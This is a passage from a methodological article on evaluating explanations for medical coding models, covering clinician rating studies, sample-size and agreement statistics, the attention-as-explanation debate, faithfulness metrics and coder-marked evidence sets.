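| 82 | 46–36 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no real difference. A test at the 5 percent level should raise a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time. The uncorrected test exceeded this limit in 29 percent of the scenarios, but its highest rate was only 5.4 percent. The exact test's false alarm rate averaged only 2 percent, so it misses real differences more often than necessary. The mid-p test is the best default for a snippet study because it never exceeded the limit and detected real differences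 almost as well as the uncorrected test.

If the physician's verdicts on the two methods had been unrelated, about 49 pairs would have been discordant and z would be only 1.4. His verdicts on the same code probably tend to agree, which would make fewer pairs discordant. But to get down to 26, he would have had to accept attention's snippet for 28 of the 36 codes where he accepted the CNN's. He may have done so, but nothing published shows that he did.

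The other comparisons are weaker. Attention led logistic regression by five, which would be significant only if every discordant pair favoured attention. In the heart failure example, the physician accepted logistic regression's snippet and rejected attention's, so the lead isn't significant. The gap of two between attention and the description match can't be significant either, since z is at most 2/√2, or 1.4.

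A gap that isn't significant doesn't show that two methods are equally good. If attention and the description match had 30 discordant pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would range from 13 points in favour of the description match to 9 points in favour of attention. The 2018 study's results are consistent with a sizeable lead for either method.

McNemar's test also assumes that the ratings are real rather than predicted. Wood-Doughty and colleagues ran it on predicted ratings in 2021 and reported a significant lead for their student model, but the test did not account for errors in those predictions.

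### How many cases

To plan a study, researchers have to choose the smallest difference worth detecting and the power they want, meaning the probability that the study will detect a difference of that size. Eighty percent is a common choice. They also need a guess at the share of discordant pairs. The manual for Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a command in a statistics program, gives a formula that works well here:

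> n = [(1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²)) / d]²

D is the share of discordant pairs, and d is the difference between the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 percent power. With 30 percent discordant pairs and a 10-percentage-point difference, the numerator is 1.96 × 0.548 + 0.84 × 0.539, or about 1.527. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 233.2, which rounds up to 234 cases.

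| Difference to detect | 20% discordant | 30% discordant | 50% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 155 | 234 | 391 |
| 5 points | 626 | 940 | 1,568 |
| 2 points | 3,923 | 5,885 | 9,809 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. With 100 cases and 30 percent discordant pairs, a study has only about 45 percent power to detect a true 10-point difference.

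Pairing helps most when verdicts on the same case agree. In Stata's example, 100 people state their vote in two elections, and the share for one party falls from 53 to 43 percent. The power to detect the change is 35 percent if the correlation between the two votes is 0.2, and 87 percent if it is 0.8.

The share of discordant pairs is hard to guess, but *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives a range for it. The lower limit is the difference between the two rates, and the upper limit is the share expected if the verdicts were unrelated. For rates of 46 and 36 percent, the range is 10 to 49 percent. Researchers can narrow it by counting discordant pairs partway through the study, and then adjust the number of cases. They stay blinded if an assistant who holds the key reports how many discordant pairs there are without revealing which method they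 favour.

### What one rater cannot show

More cases make the estimate of one physician's preferences more precise, but they can't show whether other physicians share them. Suppose attention's true lead over another method varies between physicians with a standard deviation of 8 points. A study with one physician and 234 cases has a standard error of about 3.5 points from the choice of cases and 8 from the choice of physician, or 8.7 combined. A 10-point lead would then be weak evidence about physicians in general, even though it is significant by McNemar's test. Six physicians rating the same cases would reduce the combined standard error to 4.8 points or less.

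With at least two raters, researchers can measure agreement. The simplest measure is the share of snippets that get the same mark from both, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two physicians rate 100 snippets. They both accept 35 and both reject 40, so they agree on 75 percent. The first alone accepts another 15, and the second alone accepts another 10, so the first accepts 50 percent and the second 45 percent. If they rated at random at these rates, both would accept 0.50 × 0.45 of the snippets and both would reject 0.50 × 0.55, for a chance agreement of 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.50. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance would give 0.

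Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most snippets. If two coders each accept 10 of 100 snippets but only 2 of the same ones, they agree on 84 percent. They would agree on 82 percent by chance, so kappa is only 0.11. This matters for poor methods, such as the linear student, whose snippets coders rejected nine times in ten. A study should therefore publish the full table of marks along with kappa. Fleiss's kappa works for larger panels, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing ratings and for ordered answers such as "no", "yes" and "yes, highly informative".

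Two raters can disagree on many individual snippets and still agree on which method is better. A strict rater might accept 20 percent of attention's snippets and 10 percent of the CNN's, while a lenient one accepts 70 and 60 percent. Their kappa will be poor, but both put attention ahead by 10 points. Raters can also have good overall agreement but prefer opposite methods on the few codes where the methods differ. Each rater's ranking is therefore worth reporting separately.

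A pilot can help decide how many raters each case needs. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings made by language models, uses the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of an average of k ratings:

> reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same item. In an earlier collection of 11,075 drawings, ρ for creativity was 0.39, but averaging eight ratings raised the reliability to 0.84. If ρ for snippets were 0.5, averaging three ratings would give a reliability of 0.75. That is enough to judge individual snippets fairly well, but three raters are a small sample of clinicians.

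### Several codes from one note

An average summary has about 16 codes, so a comparison could take several from each, but those cases wouldn't be independent. If a doctor abbreviates every diagnosis, for example, the description match will fail on most codes in that summary, while attention may still succeed. Four codes from that summary provide less evidence about the two methods than four codes from different summaries.

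The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per note and ρ is now the correlation between cases from the same note. For a paired comparison, ρ should be calculated from the difference between the two methods on each case, because anything in the note that helps both equally cancels out. With four codes per note and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.6, so a study that needs 234 independent cases would need 375 codes from 94 notes. Using one code from each of 234 notes would require fewer ratings, but more reading if raters open the full notes.

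Each item adds less information when it belongs to a large cluster. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of chatbots that yield to false medical claims, two people checked 480 verdicts by an automated judge. The verdicts concerned just ten medical questions, with 48 verdicts per question. Even a correlation of 0.05 between verdicts on the same question would give a design effect of 3.35, so the 480 items would carry about as much information as 143 independent ones. The researchers planned for this and calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole questions instead of single items.

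When several raters mark several codes from each note, a mixed model can handle both kinds of dependence. It might look like this:

> log-odds of acceptance = method + rater + note + code + (rater × method) + (note × method)

The study is designed to estimate the method term. The model treats the raters, notes and codes as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each group varies. The plain rater term captures strictness, which affects all methods alike. The rater × method term captures tastes, such as one physician's fondness for explicit diagnoses, and the note × method term captures notes that suit one method better than another. These last two terms widen the uncertainty about which method is better, and a model with only the first four terms can understate this uncertainty. Two or three raters provide too little information to estimate how much tastes vary, so the researchers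 can do little more than show each rater's results.

The bootstrap is a simpler alternative. A program draws a random sample of notes and a random sample of raters from the study, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the methods. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results give a confidence interval.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used this approach to measure how ignoring who did the rating affects significance tests. They simulated comparisons between a better and a worse model, using 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.045 when they kept track of raters across conversations and 0.019 when they didn't. In a collection of social media comments, keeping track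 of raters raised the number of ratings needed for significance from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures. The exact figures won't carry over to clinicians and snippets, but an analysis that treats every rating as independent should still find too many significant differences.

### Four or more methods

Comparing four methods in pairs takes six tests, and comparing five takes ten. If six tests were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. The tests aren't independent when they share methods and cases, but the risk is still well above 5 percent.

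The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With six tests, a p-value has to be below 0.0083, which corresponds to a z of 2.64. Attention's lead over the CNN would then be significant only with 14 or fewer discordant pairs, instead of 26 or fewer. Planning for the correction raises the number of cases needed to detect a 10-point difference from 234 to about 360. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, and stops at the first one that isn't below its threshold.

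Researchers can also start with one overall test, Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to three or more methods and checks whether they could all have the same acceptance rate. For the four methods of 2018, Q would have to exceed 7.8 to be significant. As with McNemar's test, the published totals aren't enough to calculate it, but Q would be about 3.5 if the physician's verdicts on the four snippets for a code were unrelated, and higher if they tended to agree.

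The easiest solution is to name one main comparison before the study starts, such as attention against the description match. Researchers can then test that comparison at the full 5 percent threshold and use the others to suggest what later studies should test.

If raters choose the better of two snippets instead of marking each one, the Bradley–Terry model can turn the choices into a ranking. It gives each method a strength s and assumes that

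> probability that method i beats method j = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Suppose attention has a strength of 3, integrated gradients 2 and random snippets 1. Attention should then beat integrated gradients 60 percent of the time and random snippets 75 percent. A program finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. Raters don't need to see every pair of methods for every code, because the model can compare two methods through a third that both were compared with. If a rater picks the best of several snippets, an extension called the Plackett–Luce model calculates the probability of that choice by dividing the chosen method's strength by the sum of all the strengths on the sheet.

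The strengths the model estimates are relative, so the top method may still produce mostly bad snippets. The model also assumes a single order from best to worst, so it can't represent a case where method A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Its basic form doesn't allow ties, which are unavoidable when methods produce identical snippets. It also treats choices as independent, so the confidence intervals again have to come from resampling notes and raters.

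Ranking many systems also takes a lot of judgements. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which ranked computer voices in Indian languages, the order became stable at 100 to 200 raters. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) simulated its study beforehand to see how often it would recover the right ranking of 24 systems, and on that basis set a minimum of 80 participants with 30 comparisons each. Few researchers could recruit that many clinicians, so most would do better to compare three or four methods. A simulation is still useful for a small study, because it can include ties, clustered notes and differences between raters, which the simple formulas leave out.

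### What clinical evaluations use

Panels in published clinical evaluations are much smaller. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies, most of which had people evaluate 100 outputs or fewer. Studies of decision support, the closest category to code suggestions, had a median of two evaluators and 22 outputs. If 30 percent of 22 pairs were discordant, all of those roughly seven pairs would have to favour the same method to reach significance. Studies with more evaluators tended to have fewer outputs, which suggests that researchers often trade one for the other.

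A newer review, *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026), covers 71 studies published up to July 2025. Of these, 22 used one or two evaluators, 25 used three to five, and 21 used six or more; the number was unclear in the other three. Among the studies of clinical uses, having too few evaluators was the second most common limitation that researchers acknowledged, after the subjectivity of the ratings.

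The analysis is often poorly matched to the design too. The most common tests in the review by Tam and colleagues were the t-test, used in 17 studies, and the Mann–Whitney and chi-square tests, used in 11 each. The standard forms of the last two are for independent groups. McNemar's test isn't among the eleven most common methods, and only five studies used Cohen's kappa. Some of these studies may have compared separate groups, but any that rated several systems on the same questions lost the advantage of pairing.

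Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 outputs and six evaluators for clinical uses. The 130 comes from the upper quarter of past studies, not from a power calculation. With 30 percent discordant pairs, 130 outputs would be enough to detect a difference of about 13 points. They also recommend retraining the evaluators and repeating the ratings until kappa reaches 0.7. Retraining makes sense when disagreement comes from unclear instructions, but if clinicians really differ about what counts as good evidence, it can hide the variation that a study with several raters is supposed to measure. The main analysis should therefore use the ratings that evaluators gave before any discussion.

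A stronger study is feasible if raters see only the snippets. At one minute per sheet, six clinicians could each rate 240 codes, each from a different note, in four hours. Detecting a 5-point difference would require 940 cases, which would take each clinician almost 16 hours, so that study would probably have to divide the cases among a larger panel.

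## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

A rater sees the note, the code and the snippet, but not the calculation that led from the note to the code. Two networks might both assign 584.9 to the same note, one because of "AKI" and the other because of "IV fluids". Raters would give a snippet around "AKI" the same mark for both, although it explains only the first network's prediction. More raters or better blinding can't fix this. Researchers measure faithfulness by changing the model's input or its internal weights and recording what happens to the prediction.

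### How ratings can reward hidden errors

A faithful explanation of a bad prediction should look bad, like the earlier "warfarin" snippet, and a clinician will reject it.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, of which 70 are correct. One explanation method accurately shows the words the model used. Another searches the note for whatever best supports the predicted code. Clinicians might accept their snippets as follows (the numbers are invented):

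| | Faithful method | Search for support |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, code correct | 42 | 42 |
| Accepted, code wrong | 3 | 15 |
| Total accepted | 45 | 57 |
| Share of accepted snippets with a wrong code | 7% | 26% |

The search produces 12 more convincing snippets than the faithful method, and all 12 support wrong codes. A reviewer who approves every code with a convincing snippet would approve 15 wrong codes with the search and 3 with the faithful method.

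Reporting results separately for correct and wrong codes would reveal this problem, but not when the model assigned a correct code for a poor reason. Suppose the patient on warfarin does have atrial fibrillation, but the model based the code on the drug alone. Clinicians would give the faithful snippet a low mark and the search a high one. The faithful snippet is still more useful to whoever maintains the model, because it shows that the model will fail on the next patient who takes warfarin for a clot.

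Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, say that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario" when the explanation has legal consequences.

### The dispute over attention

The physician in 2018 and the coders in 2022 judged attention favorably, but researchers have openly disputed whether its weights are faithful since 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. The latter two measures agreed well with each other, but attention often agreed with neither. Jain and Wallace then replaced the attention weights of trained models with very different ones, and the predictions often stayed the same. They concluded that standard attention "should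 not be treated" as an explanation.

The weights can change without changing the prediction when neighbouring positions carry nearly the same information, like "AKI" and the comma after it. Suppose that, with all the weight, "AKI" would contribute 3.2 to the log-odds of code 584.9, the comma 3.0 and the rest of the note 0.5, and that the constant is −1. With weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the total is 2.06 and the probability is 0.89. If "AKI" and the comma swap weights, the explanation highlights the comma instead of the diagnosis, but the total only falls to 1.89 and the probability to 0.87.

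In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) repeated the experiments on hospital notes. They used MIMIC-III to predict readmission, death within a year, and 25 groups of conditions, including acute kidney failure and heart rhythm disturbances. They also predicted complications of hip and knee surgery for 7,174 patients at another hospital. One of their networks was an LSTM, which reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of earlier words.

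For the LSTM, the average correlation between attention and gradients, measured by Kendall's tau, ranged from 0.24 to 0.49. Kendall's tau is the share of word pairs that both methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The 0.24 came from the task with 25 groups of conditions, the one most like medical coding, and means the two methods agreed on about 62 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. A simpler network that processes each word separately reached 0.89 on the same task. This suggests that attention misleads mainly when the numbers at one position carry information from elsewhere in the note.

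Jain and colleagues also shuffled each note's attention weights 100 times, and searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. In most cases the prediction changed little. In one example from the paper, the probability moved only from 0.694 to 0.699.

Their last experiment was new. They trained a logistic regression, turned the sizes of its word coefficients into weights that sum to one, and put these in place of the LSTM's own attention weights when it made its predictions. The table gives the AUC for each task:

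| Task | LSTM without attention | LSTM with its own attention | LSTM with substituted weights | Logistic regression alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 25 groups of conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

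The LSTM needed some attention weights, but on most tasks it did nearly as well with weights from a different model. The loss was largest on the 25 groups of conditions. The substitutes also favoured words that predict the outcome, so the weights aren't arbitrary. But the results show that a network can work almost equally well with more than one sensible set of weights, so a reader can't take any one set as the reason for a prediction.

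### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. (Wiegreffe was also an author of the CAML paper.) A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had instead picked new weights for each text separately, independently of those parameters, and hadn't shown that any single model would produce such weights across a whole dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

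"Attention is not not Explanation" describes four tests on LSTMs, using film reviews, news articles and two MIMIC-III tasks, one about diabetes and one about whether a patient's anaemia was acute or chronic. The first test gave every word the same attention weight. This lowered F1 by less than one point on the news articles, so shuffling the weights there proves little, because the model performs almost as well without them. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia.

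Next they trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much attention varies from that change alone. It varied a good deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights found by Jain and Wallace less surprising. This variation is also a problem for using attention as an explanation, because retraining a model could change the snippets it highlights.

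In the most informative test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the LSTM's attention weights and imposed them on a much simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights identify important words, they should help this network too. They compared these weights with equal weights, with weights the simple network learned, and with weights from an "adversary", a complete model they trained to imitate the LSTM's predictions while attending to different words.

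| Weights imposed on the simple network | F1, diabetes | F1, anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The LSTM's weights were better than those the simple network learned, so they contain information about which words matter. The adversary's weights were much worse for diabetes, but that comparison favours the LSTM because the adversary's weights had been pushed so far from the LSTM's that its own F1 on diabetes was only 0.690. For anaemia, the adversary's weights were as good as the LSTM's.

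Less extreme adversaries imitated the LSTM closely. One diabetes adversary matched the LSTM's F1 of 0.775, and its probabilities differed from the LSTM's by about 1.5 percentage points on average. Their attention weights were 0.41 apart on a scale from 0 (identical) to 0.69. Without any pressure to attend differently, the distance was 0.10. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore confirmed part of their opponents' case with a stricter method, showing that two whole models can make nearly the same predictions on hospital notes while attending to noticeably different words.

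Jain and Wallace found that attention often disagrees with more direct measures of influence, and that a prediction often doesn't depend on one particular set of weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that trained weights are far from meaningless, and that it is harder to find a model with different weights than to invent different weights for a single text. Serrano and Smith reached an intermediate conclusion in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and found that attention "noisily predicts" importance, while rankings based on gradients often predicted the effects better. The results from training adversarial models may also be specific to classification, since in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) the same training method failed to produce different weights for question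 answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Neither side tested CAML. Its filters span ten words, so a large weight can't land on a comma because of a diagnosis three paragraphs away, as it might in an LSTM. It can still land on a passage that lowers the probability. Multiplying each weight by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that weight solves this. In CAML that gradient, taken before the sigmoid, is β · hₙ, which gives

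> score of position n = αₙ × (β · hₙ)

This is exactly what the position adds to the total. In the earlier toy example, the passage around "AKI" adds 0.96 × 3.3, or about 3.2, and the one around "vomiting" adds 0.02.

Recent methods for transformers also multiply attention weights by their gradients. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, combine this product with Shapley values and drop the negative gradients, so that only words that support the prediction count. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, which covers codes and laboratory values instead of text, gradient-weighted attention was more faithful than integrated gradients in four of six combinations of model and task, and ran about 15 times faster. It beat each of the remaining methods in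 at least five of the six. Attention may therefore be useful in an explanation even if the raw weights alone are a poor guide to the model.

### Deleting the evidence

The benchmark compared its methods with two scores that are now standard. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined them for a passage r from a text x, where m is the probability the model gives to its prediction:

> comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
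>
> sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is high if removing the passage used as the explanation lowers the model's confidence in its prediction. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because a low score means that the passage alone gives nearly the same prediction as the whole text.

Suppose a model gives 584.9 a probability of 0.94 for the invented note about kidney injury, and two methods pick different passages:

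| Passage | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AKI, likely prerenal" | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| "Creatinine 3.1 on arrival, baseline 0.9" | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.59 |

A physician might well prefer the creatinine passage, which is good evidence of kidney injury, but this model barely used it.

The two scores can also conflict. If the note mentions "AKI" twice and either mention is enough to produce the prediction, each mention has comprehensiveness close to zero but excellent sufficiency. A snippet study that reports only comprehensiveness would wrongly mark such a snippet as unfaithful.

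DeYoung and colleagues tested attention, gradients and LIME on seven datasets. Attention had the lowest comprehensiveness on all seven, although on five it agreed best with the evidence that people had marked. The gap between these two measures was widest for reports of clinical trials. There, attention found the marked passages far better than random scores did, but deleting its top words affected the prediction no more than deleting random ones. That model was not very accurate, so few words may have affected its predictions at all. Even so, the highlights would have impressed a person who saw nothing else.

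These scores would add little work to a rating study that uses a single model. For each snippet, a program runs the model on the text without the snippet's fourteen words, then on those words alone, and repeats both steps with a random passage of the same length. The researchers can then check whether clinicians preferred the snippets that affected the model's output. Some work on medical coding, such as *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, already considers faithfulness alongside plausibility.

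### Broken text and incomparable scores

Deleting words leaves text unlike anything in the model's training data. If the probability then falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or just the broken sentences. Fourteen words on their own are even further from a normal discharge summary, so this problem affects sufficiency more than comprehensiveness.

Miok and colleagues wrote a short, realistic note about a woman with chest pain and used LIME to generate 500 versions with random words masked. Their model still gave 86 of them a probability above 0.75 of a long hospital stay. One version, which began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes, chronic disease", scored 0.778. They see this as a fundamental flaw in methods that perturb the text. The example is limited evidence for that, because the fragment still mentions diabetes, chronic disease and nitroglycerin, and a model that relies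 on single words could reasonably stay confident. They also don't give the probability for the intact note, so we can't tell how far the masking lowered it.

Their deletion test on 20 real summaries is more useful. They removed LIME's ten top words one at a time. The classifier's confidence usually dropped sharply after the first one or two and levelled off after three or four, while removing random words had a weaker effect. Only a few of LIME's ten words mattered much to the classifier, so a clinician who rates all ten highlights is mostly rating words that had little effect on its confidence.

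Some of LIME's odd choices might be faithful to the model. Underscores replace names and dates in these notes, and a note about a longer stay may contain more of them, so a model could learn that association. LIME's highlighting of underscores, which Miok and colleagues treat as a weakness, might then be accurate. Deleting the underscores and rerunning the model would show whether it had relied on them.

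Deletion tests also depend on how many words the researchers delete. To avoid choosing one number, they often delete more and more words in order of importance and average the drops in probability. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, showed that it can't be compared across models. Their simplest example has two linear models with four yes-or-no inputs, all set to 1:

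> model 1 = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄
>
> model 2 = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1, and each model's coefficients explain it perfectly. Removing the inputs one by one, from most to least important, produces cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 in model 1's output, an average of 0.75. For model 2 the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Model 2's explanation seems more faithful only because the model relies mainly on one input.

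Real networks differ even more. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for one and poor for the other. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had compared such scores across models. They propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion could produce:

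> normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The possible range is 0.50 to 0.75 for model 1 and 0.35 to 0.90 for model 2. When each range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a score of 0.725 becomes 0.90 for model 1 and 0.68 for model 2.

Even an approximate search for the two limits took about ten minutes for a text of 512 word pieces. The time grows at least with the square of the length, so an average discharge summary would take well over an hour. Normalising hardly changed the order of the explanation methods within one model, so researchers who follow the advice to explain a single model can usually skip it. A comparison like the one in 2018, with four methods and three models, would need it.

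The test may also favour methods that resemble it. LIME and occlusion score words by hiding them, so they have an advantage when the test also hides words. LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six of DeYoung and colleagues' seven datasets, and some of that lead may come from this resemblance.

### When methods disagree

If several methods explain the same prediction faithfully, one might expect them to pick similar words. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) checked this for SHAP, LIME, occlusion, gradients multiplied by the input, and attention multiplied by its gradient. The model sorts medical abstracts into five categories. The researchers took the top 20 words from each method and, for each pair of methods, divided the number of words both had picked by the number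 either had picked.

| Category of the abstract | Average overlap between methods | Share of the category's abstracts classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 0.33 | 86% |
| Digestive diseases | 0.30 | 77% |
| Cardiovascular diseases | 0.28 | 84% |
| Nervous system diseases | 0.24 | 75% |
| General conditions | 0.17 | 6% |

The average overlap was 0.27, which for two lists of 20 different words means eight or nine in common. It was highest between SHAP and LIME, which work in similar ways, at 0.31, and lowest between SHAP and gradient-weighted attention, at 0.19. For the abstract on a general condition, LIME and occlusion had an overlap of 0.036, or one shared word out of 28.

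Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that methods agree more where the model is more accurate, and suggest using disagreement as a warning sign, which is attractive because it needs no clinician or correct answer. They compared the methods on only five abstracts, one per category, each chosen because the model had classified it correctly and it contained clear clinical terms. Although this sample can show that methods disagree, it is too small and selective to show how disagreement varies with accuracy.

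Agreement doesn't guarantee a plausible explanation either. For the nervous system abstract, about children learning to speak after corrective surgery, the only word all five methods picked was "flap". Few clinicians would accept a surgical flap as evidence of a neurological disease, but if the five methods are right, the model relied on it. In a separate check of the model's mistakes, the model had classified a study of the safety of outpatient lung biopsies under cancer, and SHAP traced the error to the word "biopsy". A rater would give that explanation a low mark, although it is what someone would need to see to catch the error.

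Methods can also disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. When a note mentions "AKI" twice, occlusion hides one mention at a time and gives each a score near zero, while SHAP divides their combined effect between them. In this case, no pair of scores can both match the effect of hiding each mention alone and add up to the effect of hiding both. A rating study has to pick one snippet from each method, so the disagreement will appear in its results as a difference in quality.

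LIME's scores can change from run to run, especially on a long note, and this instability is harder to excuse. A regression on 500 masked versions of a 1,485-word summary has almost three times as many coefficients to estimate as data points. Miok and colleagues infer the instability from the method's design but don't measure it. A simple test would be to run LIME ten times on each note with different random seeds and count how often the snippet stays the same. If it changes in half the runs, clinicians' ratings of one run are weak evidence about LIME.

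Retraining the model can also change the explanation. In *When Attention Fails*, Yadav and Subbian compared a thousand variants of a model for clinical time series and found that the attention scores for the same case varied widely. In the benchmark on codes and laboratory values, SHAP and integrated gradients did better than random scores in all nine combinations of model and task, but LIME and DeepLIFT, a faster relative of integrated gradients, each did worse than random scores in three. Those results may not carry over to notes, but they are a good reason to include random snippets in tests of faithfulness as well as in ratings.

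### Rationales written by language models

A language model can explain a code fluently, and its explanation will usually sound sensible because the model learned from text in which people give sensible reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the extreme case, a separate text generator that learns from explanations people wrote. Its output will be plausible, but nothing makes it reflect how the classifier reached its prediction. The specialists who rated written explanations of long hospital stays in the *TT-XAI* study could not have detected this problem because they saw only the text.

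If a model states the code before the reason, the reason can't have influenced the code. If it quotes a passage first, as the 2026 model *From Documents to Spans* does, the code may depend on the passage. Researchers can test this by replacing the quotation with another one before the model writes the code and seeing whether the code changes. They can also delete the quoted passage from the note and run the model again, which is another form of the comprehensiveness test.

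Neither test will find an influence that the rationale leaves out, so researchers also have to change something else in the input. Suppose they add a line saying that a colleague suspects tubular necrosis, and the model switches from 584.9 to 584.5. If the rationale cites only the creatinine values, which were already in the input, it omits what changed the answer. A clinician reading it would see a reasonable argument based on real laboratory results.

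*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) describes activation patching, a test that replaces some of a network's internal numbers with those from a run on a different input and records how the output changes. A rationale counts as faithful if the same internal numbers matter for the answer and for the rationale. On two sets of everyday reasoning questions, models with more faithful rationales also tended to write more plausible ones, as judged by GPT-4o. However, the comparison covered only a small number of models, and larger models tended to do better on both measures. It also included no medical questions or clinician judges. The result doesn't establish that the more convincing of two rationales from the same model is the more faithful one, which a clinician choosing between them would need to know.

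Developers can avoid part of the problem by splitting the system in two. One model selects a passage, and a second model predicts the code from that passage alone, so the prediction must come from the selected text. DeYoung and colleagues tested systems of this kind on several tasks. On film reviews, the best one had an F1 of 0.92, against 0.97 for a model given the whole review. On a fact-checking task, the best one had an F1 of 0.88, about the same as the 0.87 for a model given the full text. For discharge summaries, any drop in performance would probably depend on how often the evidence for a code is spread over several passages. The selected passage could still be a bad reason for the code, but the clinician would be judging the text that the second model used.

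## Comparing explanations with evidence marked by professional coders

A blind rating covers only the snippets the raters saw. To test a new method, researchers have to bring the raters back or predict how they would rate its explanations, and prediction worked poorly for Wood-Doughty and colleagues. Researchers can instead have professional coders mark the evidence for each code once, before anyone runs a method. A program can then score any number of methods by how much their highlights overlap with the spans the coders marked.

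### What the coders marked

*MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) was the first public collection of this kind. It covers 302 admissions from MIMIC-III, and two teams of two professional coders marked it under different instructions. The inpatient team, which specialises in hospital stays, marked sufficient evidence, meaning enough to justify each code without also marking equally good passages elsewhere. The second team, which codes doctors' fees, marked complete evidence, meaning every passage that supports a code. This took much longer, so the second team finished only 52 of the 302 admissions. The inpatient team marked about 1.2 spans per code and the second team 3.4. Both teams' spans were typically about two words long.

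*The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the sufficient evidence was part of the complete evidence, as one would expect, on the notes that both teams had marked. The teams agreed on 331 codes, but the inpatient team's evidence was a strict subset of the other team's for only 55 of them. A strict subset may exclude codes for which the teams marked exactly the same words, so the true figure could be higher. Even so, a method that reproduced one team's marks perfectly would often look wrong when compared with the other's.

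The coders' agreement was also modest at first. Both members of each team marked the same three charts, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for the inpatient team and 0.24 for the other team. After they reviewed each other's work and a supervisor settled the remaining disputes, alpha rose to 0.97 and 0.96. The initial figures are a better guide to how much a third coder's marks would differ. Some of the disagreement was harmless, since two coders often marked the same diagnosis in different places.

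### Four ways to count a match

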